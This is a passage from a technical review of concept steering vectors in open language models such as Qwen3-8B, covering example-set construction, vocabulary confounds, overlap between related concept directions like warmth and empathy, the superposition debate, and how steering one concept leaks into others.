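Both generators are language models, so this comparison can't detect habits that language models share. To test the vectors on other text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched samples of 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for each pole of each pair, and kept the 128 highest-scoring texts. A language model then judged whether the passages with the strongest activations in each text clearly expressed the concept. About half the texts contained at least one that did, which is strong evidence that the vectors carry information about their concepts, but the rest had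 no confirmed match. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined single tokens and found that 51.5% of its emotion vectors' peaks fell on tokens with no conceptual content. The figure for random directions was 66.0%, so the emotion vectors did only modestly better than chance.

### Could it all be vocabulary?

The main rival explanation for these results is that the vectors detect particular words rather than concepts. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of Scherbakov and colleagues' 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of their 200 about hiding one.

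To test how well vocabulary alone separates the poles, the researchers built a classifier that used no language model activations. They represented each English story by its counts of words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appear in many stories. They subtracted one pole's average counts from the other's and scored held-out stories along the difference. The median AUROC was 0.986, or 0.984 after they removed 107 common function words. With 128 stories per pole, activation vectors reached 0.985 to 0.997 on the full multilingual pool. Near-perfect sorting is therefore not evidence that a vector represents anything more abstract than word choice.

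Word counts work less well for some concepts, with an AUROC of only 0.719 for egoism against altruism and 0.834 for truthfulness against lying. Both concepts also converge slowly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a similar spread on other datasets. Word counts detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.90 and jailbreaking with 0.98, but sentiment was harder because it depends on how words combine, as in "not bad".

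Scherbakov and colleagues next tested whether the vectors depend on a few distinctive words. For ten pairs, they replaced every occurrence of the 30 words most characteristic of each pole with a bland noun such as "thing" or "place", then recomputed the Qwen3-8B vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine fell to 0.91 for universalism and to 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees, for "utilitarian push". When they replaced 60 other words as a control, every cosine was 0.98 or higher.

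This makes it unlikely that most vectors depend on a short list of telltale words. They could still depend on vocabulary more broadly, because the difference between two poles can be spread over hundreds of words, and removing 60 leaves the rest. The researchers did not report whether word counts could still separate the masked stories. If word counts could, a vector that hardly changed after masking might still reflect vocabulary. The result for "utilitarian push" also shows that researchers have to run the test on each concept, because word counts separated its poles less well than those of several pairs whose vectors hardly changed.

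The transfer between languages is better evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because a vector built without German stories can't be based on which German words go with which pole. But a model may represent "sorry" and its German equivalent similarly, so the vector could still reflect word meanings instead of the situation in the story.

Steering changes the model's vocabulary. With 20 pairs in Qwen3-8B, the target pole's characteristic words made up 1.87% of the words in unsteered answers, 2.83% at a strength of 0.25 and 3.99% at 0.5. Any successful steering should cause some increase, since warm text contains warm words. But the steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale of 0 to 2, rose only from 1.33 to 1.35 between strengths 0.25 and 0.5, so the additional characteristic words seem to have added almost nothing to the quality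 of the answers.

### Texts that don't name the emotion

Removing the obvious words before building the examples tests the objection directly. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, did this for emotions by writing 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion only through circumstances and behaviour. One suggests grief with a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photograph and an urn. The vignettes cover eight emotions, with three topics per emotion and four vignettes per topic. The set also includes 96 neutral texts on the same topics. For comparison, he used 80 crowdsourced texts that name their emotions. He trained linear probes on the activations of six models with one to nine billion parameters.

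A probe could distinguish emotional vignettes from neutral ones even when they contained no emotion words, with an AUROC of 0.999 or higher in every model. Keeman also wrote 24 detailed but unemotional texts, about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, to check that the probe wasn't simply detecting vivid writing. The probe classified none of them as emotional.

Identifying which of the eight emotions a vignette conveyed was harder. The AUROC was 0.999 or 1.000 on keyword texts, which named their emotions, but on the vignettes it was 0.93 to 0.95 in the one-billion-parameter models and 0.98 to 0.99 in the larger ones. Probes trained on the vignettes also transferred better to the keyword texts (0.92 to 0.96) than the reverse (0.81 to 0.94). It therefore seems better to build a direction from texts that don't name the concept, although Keeman tested only probes, not difference-in-means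 directions, and did not steer with them. In four of the six models, the activations clustered more strongly by text collection than by emotion, so they still strongly reflected the type of text.

Keeman's results count heavily against the hypothesis that models merely spot emotion terms. He concludes that they falsify keyword spotting in general, but he checked his vignettes only against fixed lists of emotion and sentiment words. Those lists don't include words such as "urn", which is a strong clue to grief but not an emotion term. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) describes another keyword-free collection with a similar check. Words from a standard emotion lexicon were slightly rarer in its emotional texts than in its neutral ones, but such a lexicon also omits clues like "urn". Keeman wrote all of his vignettes himself, and no independent readers confirmed which emotions they convey.

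*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests the broader version of the objection. Its baseline averages static word vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs and so can't represent how words combine. These averages could identify emotions in stories that were not allowed to name them, even on new topics. The vectors for the emotion words alone (such as "desperate") reproduced most of the result, because the stories contain many words that tend to occur near the banned one. Directions built from the averaged word vectors of whole stories scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher in AUROC than those for single emotion words. Identifying emotions in keyword-free stories therefore doesn't show that a language model represents anything beyond which words tend to occur together.

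Better tests keep the wording nearly constant or make it misleading. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues in which a user reports taking a painkiller and only the dose changes. In all three models, some concept vectors responded more strongly as the dose rose from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, but not when the number was a count of steps walked, a difference that vocabulary can't explain. However, of the 1,036 vectors in each model, the researchers displayed the two that responded most to drugs and least to steps, so the result doesn't show how a typical vector behaves. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used misleading wording to test probes for the capabilities that a query requires. On 220 such queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three required labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for classifiers that used only the text. Concept directions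 could be tested the same way, for example with a cruel message full of kind words.

### The prompt around the story

Researchers can give the model a story as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's own answer. Scherbakov and colleagues compared five such formats, two of which also named both poles and described the contrast. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.918 to 0.972. A cosine of 0.918 is an angle of about 23 degrees, though they call the vectors "almost identical". Some of the difference comes from the model rather than the format, because they used the base model for two formats and the instruction-tuned model for the other three.

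The pairs that shifted most mainly concern how an answer is produced and presented, such as verbosity against terseness, working backward from the goal, stating assumptions explicitly, and whether the model mentions its training. Comforting against tormenting and physical violence against safety barely shifted. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that changing the format changes the register of the text, and that the directions which encode register rotate with it. That fits the result for verbosity, but formality against casualness was one of the six most stable pairs, even though it is clearly about register.

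Adding stories won't solve this problem. Format sensitivity had almost no correlation with speed of convergence, and the changes were mostly the same across concepts, so they don't average out.

### A checklist for building an example set

- Start with eight stories per pole. Concepts with a low AUROC at this size will probably need the most stories.
- Write the stories in matched pairs. The published cosines suggest that this cuts the number needed to about a quarter.
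- Decide when to stop by comparing vectors from two separate halves of the set, because AUROC levels off while the direction is still moving. For a typical concept, 250 to 300 matched pairs in each half should give a cosine of about 0.99.
- Use several writers and compare their vectors. Two generators gave a cosine of only 0.87 with about 500 pairs each, so more stories from one writer won't correct the bias.
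- Include the languages and genres in which the model will write, since directions differed between these too (cosines of about 0.95 and 0.92).
- Train a word-count classifier on the same stories. If it does as well as the vector, mask the most distinctive words, recompute the vector, and run the classifier again on the masked text.
- Leave out the concept's name, and look for words that merely suggest it. A ban on emotion words let through enough related vocabulary for averaged word vectors to identify the emotion.
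- Test the vector on texts with misleading wording, or on texts in which only one quantity changes.
- Extract the vector in the format in which the model will be steered, above all for verbosity and styles of reasoning.

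## How much the directions of related concepts overlap, and why

In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth and empathy are only 19 degrees apart. Scherbakov and colleagues compared their vector for warmth against coldness with the vectors for the other 1,035 pairs at layer 22. The table lists three of the closest, with the median for comparison.

| Compared with warmth–coldness | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
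| Empathy–indifference | 0.943 | 19° |
| Emotional availability–withdrawal | 0.887 | 27° |
| Care–harm | 0.850 | 32° |
| Median of all 1,035 other pairs | 0.163 | 81° |

The cosines fall off gradually, with no clear gap between the concepts related to warmth and the rest. The median depends partly on which concept the researchers put first in each pair. Reversing empathy–indifference, for example, would change its cosine with warmth from 0.943 to −0.943. Putting the unpleasant concept first in more pairs would therefore lower the median.

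Near-synonyms overlap even more. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues in a version of Gemma 2 27B that hadn't been trained as an assistant. The cosine is 0.987 between afraid and scared, 0.977 between joyful and happy, and 0.965 between compassionate and empathetic. These figures aren't quite on the same scale as those for Qwen3-8B, because each emotion vector is a difference from the average emotion. The 171 vectors therefore add up to zero before any rescaling, so overlap within one group of emotions has to come with negative cosines elsewhere. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Sofroniew and colleagues found negative cosines between emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness.

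### Families of concepts

Larger groups of concepts overlap too. Scherbakov and colleagues linked each concept to its nearest neighbours, used an algorithm to find families of concepts with many links to each other, and named 15 of them. The table gives the average cosine between members for six of these families, including those with the highest and lowest averages in Qwen3-8B.

| Family | Concepts | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | gemma-2-9b |
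|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Getting it right | 29 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random sets of the same sizes average about 0.07. Some families combine concepts that a person might not think of as related. The "Getting it right" family, for example, includes correct code and valid syntax as well as conscientiousness and reliability, perhaps because a story about a program that works is usually also about a careful programmer.

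The boundaries between families of emotions are blurred. In the Gemma replication, which sorted the 171 emotions into ten clusters, changing the algorithm's random starting point changed about a third of the assignments. Anger was the most clearly defined group: 95% of the ten nearest neighbours of its core emotions were in the same cluster. For warm emotions such as compassion, the figure was only 58%.

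The pattern of overlap is very similar across models. Vectors from different models have different coordinates, so Scherbakov and colleagues compared them indirectly. For each concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by cosine similarity and measured how well the rankings agreed between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. The correlation was above 0.994 for setting boundaries and active listening, and lower for procedural concepts such as "exact closed-form solution" (0.868). However, all three models processed the same stories, which could explain some of this agreement.

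### The shared component

A simple model shows what a cosine of 0.943 means. Suppose the vectors for two concepts have a part s in common, and each also has a part of its own:

v_a = s + u_a and v_b = s + u_b

If s, u_a and u_b are all perpendicular, and u_a and u_b both have length |u|, every product in v_a · v_b is zero except s · s. Each vector's squared length is |s|² + |u|², so

cosine = |s|² / (|s|² + |u|²)

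For example, let s = (4, 0, 0), u_a = (0, 1, 0) and u_b = (0, 0, 1). The two vectors are then (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), and their cosine is 16/17, or about 0.94.

In this model, the cosine between two concept vectors is the fraction of their squared length that they share. Warmth and empathy would share 94% of their squared length, with 6% specific to each. The specific part would still be 24% as long as the whole vector, because length is the square root of squared length (√0.057 ≈ 0.24).

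The 94% figure assumes that the parts specific to each concept are perpendicular. If they were exact opposites, so that warmth had more of some quality and empathy less of it, the same cosine would imply a shared fraction of (1 + 0.943) / 2, or 97%. We can't tell which assumption is right from two vectors alone, but a larger set of related concepts can show which parts recur.

Applying the formula to average cosines gives a rough estimate of nested overlap. A random set of concepts would share about 7% of the squared length, the warmth-and-care family 65%, and warmth and empathy 94%.

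### What the concepts have in common

To find the common parts, Scherbakov and colleagues scaled all 1,036 Qwen3-8B vectors to length 1 and computed their *modes*. These are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. At layer 25, the first four modes carry 50% of the total, the first six carry 64%, and 46 are needed to reach 90%. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the modes' shares, the effective number of modes is

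1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

This measure would be exactly ten if ten dimensions had equal shares, and it is 10.3 for the Qwen3-8B vectors. The vectors extend into many more than ten dimensions, but a few dimensions account for most of their spread.

The effective number also measures how much concepts overlap in general. For vectors of length 1, it equals one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs, so a value of 10.3 implies a root-mean-square cosine of √(1/10.3), or 0.31. Unlike the median for warmth, this figure doesn't depend on which pole the researchers wrote first, because squaring removes the sign. Random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.016, so the concepts overlap about twenty times as much as random directions would. Closely related concepts account for little of this overlap, because pairs within the 15 named families make up only about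 3% of all pairs.

The researchers named the first six modes after the concepts most closely aligned with them. The table shows their shares in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Mode | Share | A strongly aligned pair | Cosine with the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22.8% | Earning trust vs breaking trust | 0.90 |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols vs improvisation | 0.81 |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity vs inauthenticity | 0.76 |
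| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Influence-seeking vs influence-avoidance | 0.74 |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Uncertainty note vs certainty claim | 0.70 |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity vs independence | 0.64 |

The same six modes appear in the same order in all three models, and the concepts' alignments with them correlate at 0.93 to 0.99.

Researchers chose the names by looking at the concepts, so Scherbakov and colleagues checked the first name against Amazon product reviews. They subtracted the average activation of one-star reviews from that of five-star reviews to get a sentiment direction, which separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.978. In the middle layers, this direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept vectors, which closely tracks the leading mode.

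The paper concludes that a direction from the concept stories also separates reviews by sentiment, but the AUROC was computed for the direction from the reviews. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, so the leading mode is related to sentiment. But it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the mode may also contain much besides sentiment, such as whether people treat each other well.

The emotion vectors are better evidence for valence. The emotions' positions along the leading component correlate with human ratings of their pleasantness at 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B. This component accounts for about 27% of the variance in both models, close to valence's share among the 1,036 concept pairs.

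The amount that emotion directions share varies by layer. In Gemma, the leading component explains 43% of the variance at layer 10 of 46 and 27% at layer 31. Emotion directions from layer 10 are therefore likely to have more in common than those from layer 31.

### Reading a cosine against noise

Random error usually makes related concepts look less similar than they are. Suppose the true cosine between two concepts is c, and two independent estimates of the same concept have a cosine of r, with r equal for both concepts. The cosine between the estimates of the two concepts is then about r × c, because the errors lengthen the vectors but add almost nothing to their dot product, v_a · v_b. The hypothetical example below assumes a true cosine of 0.943 and uses values of r close to those Scherbakov and colleagues found at three sample sizes.

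| Stories per pole | r | Expected cosine between the two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.995 | 0.94 |

With eight stories per pole, warmth and empathy would seem only moderately similar, with an observed cosine of 0.42. Dividing that by r, which is 0.45 here, gives a corrected cosine of about 0.94. If r differs between the two concepts, the divisor is √(r_a × r_b).

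Error can also make concepts look more similar than they are. If two directions are computed from the same contrast texts, any error in the average of those texts enters both vectors and raises their cosine similarity. Interpreting that similarity therefore requires comparing it with the noise in those particular vectors.

Scherbakov and colleagues made this comparison by splitting each concept's stories into two halves, each with 500 stories per pole, and computing a vector from each half. They estimated the noise from the cosine between a concept's two vectors, adjusted for the full 1,000 stories. To measure the distance to the nearest other concept, they compared a vector from one half with the other concept's vector from the opposite half, so the two shared no sampling error. They expressed both quantities as sines of angles, and the distance was more than 2.4 times the noise for every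 concept in all three models.

The directions for warmth and empathy are 19 degrees apart, an angle with a sine of 0.33. A cosine of 0.995 between half-samples corresponds to about 0.9975 with all the stories, or a sine of 0.07. The first sine is about 4.7 times the second, so the two directions really do differ, at least for this set of stories.

The test measures only the error from drawing a limited number of stories from one corpus. The two story generators' vectors for the same concept have a cosine of about 0.87, or an angle of about 30 degrees, which is larger than the angle between warmth and empathy. One generator's warmth vector could therefore be closer to its own empathy vector than to the other generator's warmth vector. Scherbakov and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would be a harder test of whether the difference between the warmth and empathy vectors comes from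 the concepts themselves.

### Overlap in the texts

The most obvious explanation for overlap is that the concepts have similar meanings, so their example texts are similar. For example, a writer showing a warm character will probably have the character listen and offer comfort, which also shows empathy.

The replication in Gemma measured how much of the overlap exists before the model does any computation on the text. For each story, it averaged the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the first layer receives. It then computed emotion vectors from these averages in the same way as for layer 31.

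| Measure | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of afraid and scared | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of joyful and happy | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Cosine of compassionate and empathetic | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| Correlation of first component with human pleasantness ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Most of the overlap between near-synonyms is present in the embeddings. This isn't surprising, since a writer asked for one story about someone afraid and another about someone scared has little reason to write them differently. Sofroniew and colleagues also expected that a simple embedding of their stories, or even of the emotion words, might show a similar structure.

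But the correlation with human arousal ratings rises from 0.18 to 0.67 through the layers, so the model's computation after the embeddings largely produces the arrangement of emotions by arousal. The cosines between near-synonyms also rise slightly, although the layers could in principle have lowered them.

A high cosine between two directions partly reflects the similarity of the examples used to build them. The model may distinguish being afraid from being scared in some contexts, but vectors built from nearly interchangeable stories would not capture that difference.

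### Trees and curves

Similar meanings explain why neighbouring concepts overlap, but not how a whole set of concepts is arranged. The set may form a hierarchy. *Meandering on Manifolds*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, cites research in which language models represent happiness, joy and delight on one branch of a tree, and anger, rage and resentment on another.

Each level of the tree could add a component to a concept's vector. The vectors for joy and delight would then share a component for emotion and one for positive emotion, and each would have a smaller component of its own. Their cosine would be the fraction of squared length that comes from the shared components. This applies the shared-component formula at several levels, and it could produce the nested fractions of 7%, 65% and 94%.

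Park, Choe and Veitch formalised the linear representation hypothesis in 2023 and later developed a similar account of categories with another colleague. That account predicts that the step from a category to a member, such as from animal to bird, is perpendicular to the direction for the category. In the formula, u_a is likewise perpendicular to s. However, a right angle is only weak evidence for a hierarchy, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

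A strict tree also predicts that concepts on the same small branch should have similarly high cosines with one another, and distinctly lower cosines with concepts on the next branch. The gradual decline around warmth and the soft boundaries between emotion clusters don't fit this prediction very well.

A curve would fit the gradual decline better. Suppose twelve emotions are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle. Each has a cosine of 0.87 with its immediate neighbours, 0.5 with the emotions two steps away, 0 with those three steps away and −1 with the one opposite. Every emotion overlaps heavily with its neighbours, yet no component is common to all twelve. Adding more emotions to the circle would raise the cosine between neighbours without changing the arrangement.

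Goodfire's post reports that emotions lie along such a curved structure in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate six emotions in the story so far on a scale from 0 to 10. They also recorded activations at the end of each sentence without asking about emotions, and fitted a curved surface to them. In a two-dimensional map of average activations, the arrangement of the six emotions was similar to that in human ratings of valence and arousal. Such maps can distort distances, and six points are too few to show much about the shape between them. The map is therefore better evidence for the arrangement than for the curve.

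If concepts do lie on a curve, one straight direction describes each of them only approximately. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* concludes that methods that use directions, such as SAEs, can still help decompose activations as long as people remember their limitations.

A combination of these accounts would explain most of the figures above: concept directions share a few broad modes, such as valence, differ gradually along them, and each have a small part specific to the concept.

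### Superposition and the dispute about it

Superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, explains only a slight overlap between unrelated features, nothing like 0.943.

The usual theory, superposition, implies that features must overlap but doesn't predict which ones will be neighbours. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most studies of superposition assume features are uncorrelated and rarely active. That assumption doesn't hold for warmth and empathy, which often occur together. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more broadly that the locations of feature directions contain structure that superposition doesn't explain, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

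In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the evidence for superposition. That evidence concerns *neurons*, the individual units inside a layer, which become active when the input matches some pattern. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together.

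Cammarata argues that when a neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things, those things usually share a feature that researchers missed. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as an example of unrelated concepts packed arbitrarily into one neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his new interpretation, that the neuron detects V-shaped contours. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

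His alternative to superposition is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones. He describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The final set of responses looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the steps between them.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

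Reactions varied widely. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still seem to have more than one meaning. He also doubts that explaining part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete account.

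The blogger thezvi considers the essay solid but overstated in places, and warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a direct comparison. The two figures come from different models as well as different tools. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper hasn't been published yet.

This dispute bears only indirectly on concept directions. Scherbakov and colleagues find that hundreds of entries typically contribute to each of their vectors, so a vector such as the one for warmth isn't a single neuron. We therefore can't determine how much of the cosine between two concept vectors comes from packing by examining individual neurons. The two theories also differ little on warmth and empathy, because both allow related concepts to have similar representations.

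The two explanations differ more on overlap between seemingly unrelated concepts. If Cammarata is right, a closer look should usually reveal a real similarity that people had overlooked, as with cats and cars, whereas if superposition is right, some of the overlap is meaningless. The modes are slight evidence for Cammarata's explanation, since valence and the other broad contrasts account for much of the overlap among seemingly unrelated concepts. But Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts related to AI safety, many of which are clearly good or bad, so the vectors for these concepts would have valence in common under either explanation.

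### Why the cosine depends on the inner product

All these cosines use the ordinary inner product, which gives every entry of the vectors equal weight. Other weightings give different cosines. For example, the vectors (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.94. Dividing the first entry of each by 4 gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5.

The ordinary weighting is convenient, but a model's behaviour doesn't fully determine it. If someone doubled the first entry of every activation and halved all the model weights that multiply it, the model would make the same predictions, apart from the effect on steps that normalise the activation's length. The cosines between its concept directions would still change.

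Normalisation also creates unequal weights. In Gemma 2 27B, the final normalisation step multiplies some entries by up to about 82. In the replication, applying this step to the emotion vectors before converting them to tokens made the results noticeably worse, and "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for the guilty vector. The replication's explanation is that the large multipliers amplify parts of the vectors unrelated to emotion.

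Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another inner product, derived from the model's output vocabulary. They chose it so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions, which isn't necessarily the case in the ordinary coordinates.

A third option is to weight directions by how activations vary on real text. The cosine then becomes the correlation between two concepts' readings across tokens. The replication in Gemma computed these correlations for all 14,535 pairs of emotions, using 831,703 tokens from the documents on which the vectors were most active. The correlations closely matched the ordinary cosines (r = 0.907), partly because two nearly parallel vectors must give similar readings for most activations. The largest differences were among unpleasant, low-arousal near-synonyms, which have similar directions but tend to occur one at a time. For those emotions, the ordinary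 cosine exaggerates how often the two readings rise together.

The ordinary cosine is the relevant measure of overlap for steering because it determines how far a push toward warmth also moves an activation along the empathy direction. This is true even if someone prefers a different inner product for other purposes.

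## What it means for two concepts to be separable

Warmth and empathy have nearly parallel directions in Qwen3-8B, but whether that makes them inseparable depends on what "separable" means. Researchers use the word for at least three claims about a pair of concepts:

- The concepts are *distinguishable* if a probe can tell warm texts from empathetic ones, including texts it wasn't trained on.
- They have *distinct directions* if the angle between their vectors is larger than random error in the examples would produce.
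- They are *selectively steerable* if steering can make the output warmer and leave its empathy roughly unchanged.

Controlling a model's behaviour requires concepts that are selectively steerable. Testing for this means generating a lot of text and having someone judge it, whereas the other two claims can be tested with stored activations alone. Researchers may therefore be tempted to test only those two and infer selective steerability from the results.

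### From reading to steering

Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

1. A probe can tell warm texts from empathetic ones.
2. The model therefore represents warmth and empathy differently.
3. Their directions therefore differ, and part of the warmth direction is specific to warmth.
4. Pushing activations along that part makes the text warmer.
5. The same push doesn't make the text more empathetic.

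A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concepts. It may rely on vocabulary or a writer's habits, or there may be too few texts for the number of dimensions. Braun trained linear classifiers on 1,000 activations from Llama 2 7B, half from positive examples of a behaviour and half from negative ones. The classifiers separated the two groups completely, even for behaviours where steering worked badly. But he measured the separation on the same activations he had trained them on, and in the model's 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels. A probe has to be tested on new texts to establish that it has found something general.

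Two concepts can be distinguishable even if they share a direction. For example, if the activations for neutral text are at (0, 0), fearful text at (3, 4) and terrified text at (6, 8), a probe can distinguish fear from terror by distance from neutral, even though the cosine between the directions from neutral to each is 1.

Two concepts can also have distinct directions even when individual texts are hard to tell apart. Suppose that warm and empathetic texts differ on average by a fifth of the standard deviation of individual texts. A probe along that difference has an AUROC of only 0.56. But with 500 texts per concept, the random error in the average difference is about 0.06 standard deviations, so a researcher could still correctly report a difference well above noise.

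Information that a probe can read doesn't always affect the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The prompts contained the start of a sequence, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". A small trained network recovered the right next item from the activations at layer 5 about 91% of the time. But steering toward the answer "November" at layer 13 changed that word's probability by 0.000, whereas steering at layer 24 raised it by more than 0.15. Steering at middle layers can work for other targets, since Braun steered many behaviours successfully at layer 13 of Llama 2's 32. The problem may be mostly confined to facts with one-word answers.

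That leaves the claim that a push toward warmth needn't affect empathy, which we can partly check with arithmetic.

### How much a push leaks

Let h be an activation, let a and b be two concept directions scaled to length 1, and let s be the size of a push along a. The push changes the activation's projection on b by

(h + s·a) · b − h · b = s × (a · b) = s × cosine

A push of size 1 toward warmth therefore also moves an activation 0.94 units along the empathy direction and 0.16 units along the direction of a typical concept in the same collection. These unintended movements are proportional to the size of the push, s, so steering more gently reduces them and the intended movement toward warmth by the same proportion.

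Whether 0.94 units is a lot depends on how far apart empathetic and indifferent texts are. Suppose the averages for warm and cold texts are 10 units apart, and those for empathetic and indifferent texts are 5 apart. Moving an activation from cold to warm takes a push of 10, which moves it 9.4 units toward empathy, nearly twice the whole distance from indifferent to empathetic. Moving it from indifferent to empathetic takes a push of 5, which covers 4.7 units, or less than half the distance from cold to warm. The cosine is the same both ways, but the leak relative to each concept's own range is not:

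leak as a share of b's range = cosine × (length of a's vector / length of b's vector)

These figures describe activations. Using them to predict text requires assuming that the model's later layers detect empathy along the empathy vector, an assumption papers seldom state. That vector is only a difference between two averages, and the later layers may respond to some other direction. If that direction is r, also of length 1, the push changes the activation's component along r by s × (a · r).

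Take the vectors (4, 1, 0) for warmth and (4, 0, 1) for empathy, whose cosine is 0.94.

| Direction along which later layers read empathy | Effect of a push of size 1 toward warmth |
|---|---|
| The empathy vector, (4, 0, 1) scaled to length 1 | 0.94 |
| The part shared with warmth, (1, 0, 0) | 0.97 |
| The part specific to empathy, (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The cosine between two concept vectors gives only a first guess about how much steering one concept will affect the other. With the same two vectors, the effect can carry over almost completely or not at all. Even when the vectors are perpendicular, both directions can feed into the same later computation, so pushing along one changes what the model does with the other. Real layers are also nonlinear, and the direction that matters may change from one context to the next.

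### What stronger steering does to other concepts

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive what happens to the target concept and to other concepts as steering gets stronger. They use a much simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, and a single linear step turns an activation into scores for the next token. They also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

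Their central quantity is a token's *log-odds*, M: its average log-probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrast texts. It follows from their definitions that steering with a difference-in-means vector at strength α changes a token's probability from p to

p(α) ∝ p × exp(α × M)

A token's probability rises with steering strength as long as the token's M is above the average for the current output. That average rises as the output fills with high-M tokens, so most tokens' probabilities peak and then decline. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens within it, and that the target concept as a whole becomes steadily more likely. For another concept that includes neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens,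 the paper's text says the probability returns to its unsteered value at extreme strengths, but its formula gives a probability of zero.

This result offers limited reassurance about selective steering because its assumptions exclude the difficult case of words associated with more than one concept. In this model, a token is more likely after texts about its own concept and equally unlikely after texts about any other. Every token outside the target concept therefore has an M of zero or less. The model has no words like "sorry", which belongs more to empathy than to warmth but is presumably more common in warm texts than in cold ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that steering may affect concepts whose representations are entangled with the target's.

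We can keep the formula and drop that assumption. Suppose a model can choose between three words: "darling" with M = 2, "sorry" with M = 1.5 and "invoice" with M = 0.

| Strength | "darling" (warm) | "sorry" (empathetic) | "invoice" (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Steering toward warmth at strengths 1 and 2 more than doubles the probability of the empathetic word. That probability falls back toward its original value only when "darling" dominates the output, by which point the text would be useless. Very strong steering can therefore look selective simply because it suppresses all other words.

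The theory also implies that checking fluency is a poor way to detect leaks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for small pushes, the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text grows with the square of the push's strength. The change in a neighbouring word's probability grows in proportion to the strength. Halving a small push therefore cuts the damage to a quarter but the leak only to a half, so a gentle push can leave the writing fluent and still make it noticeably more empathetic.

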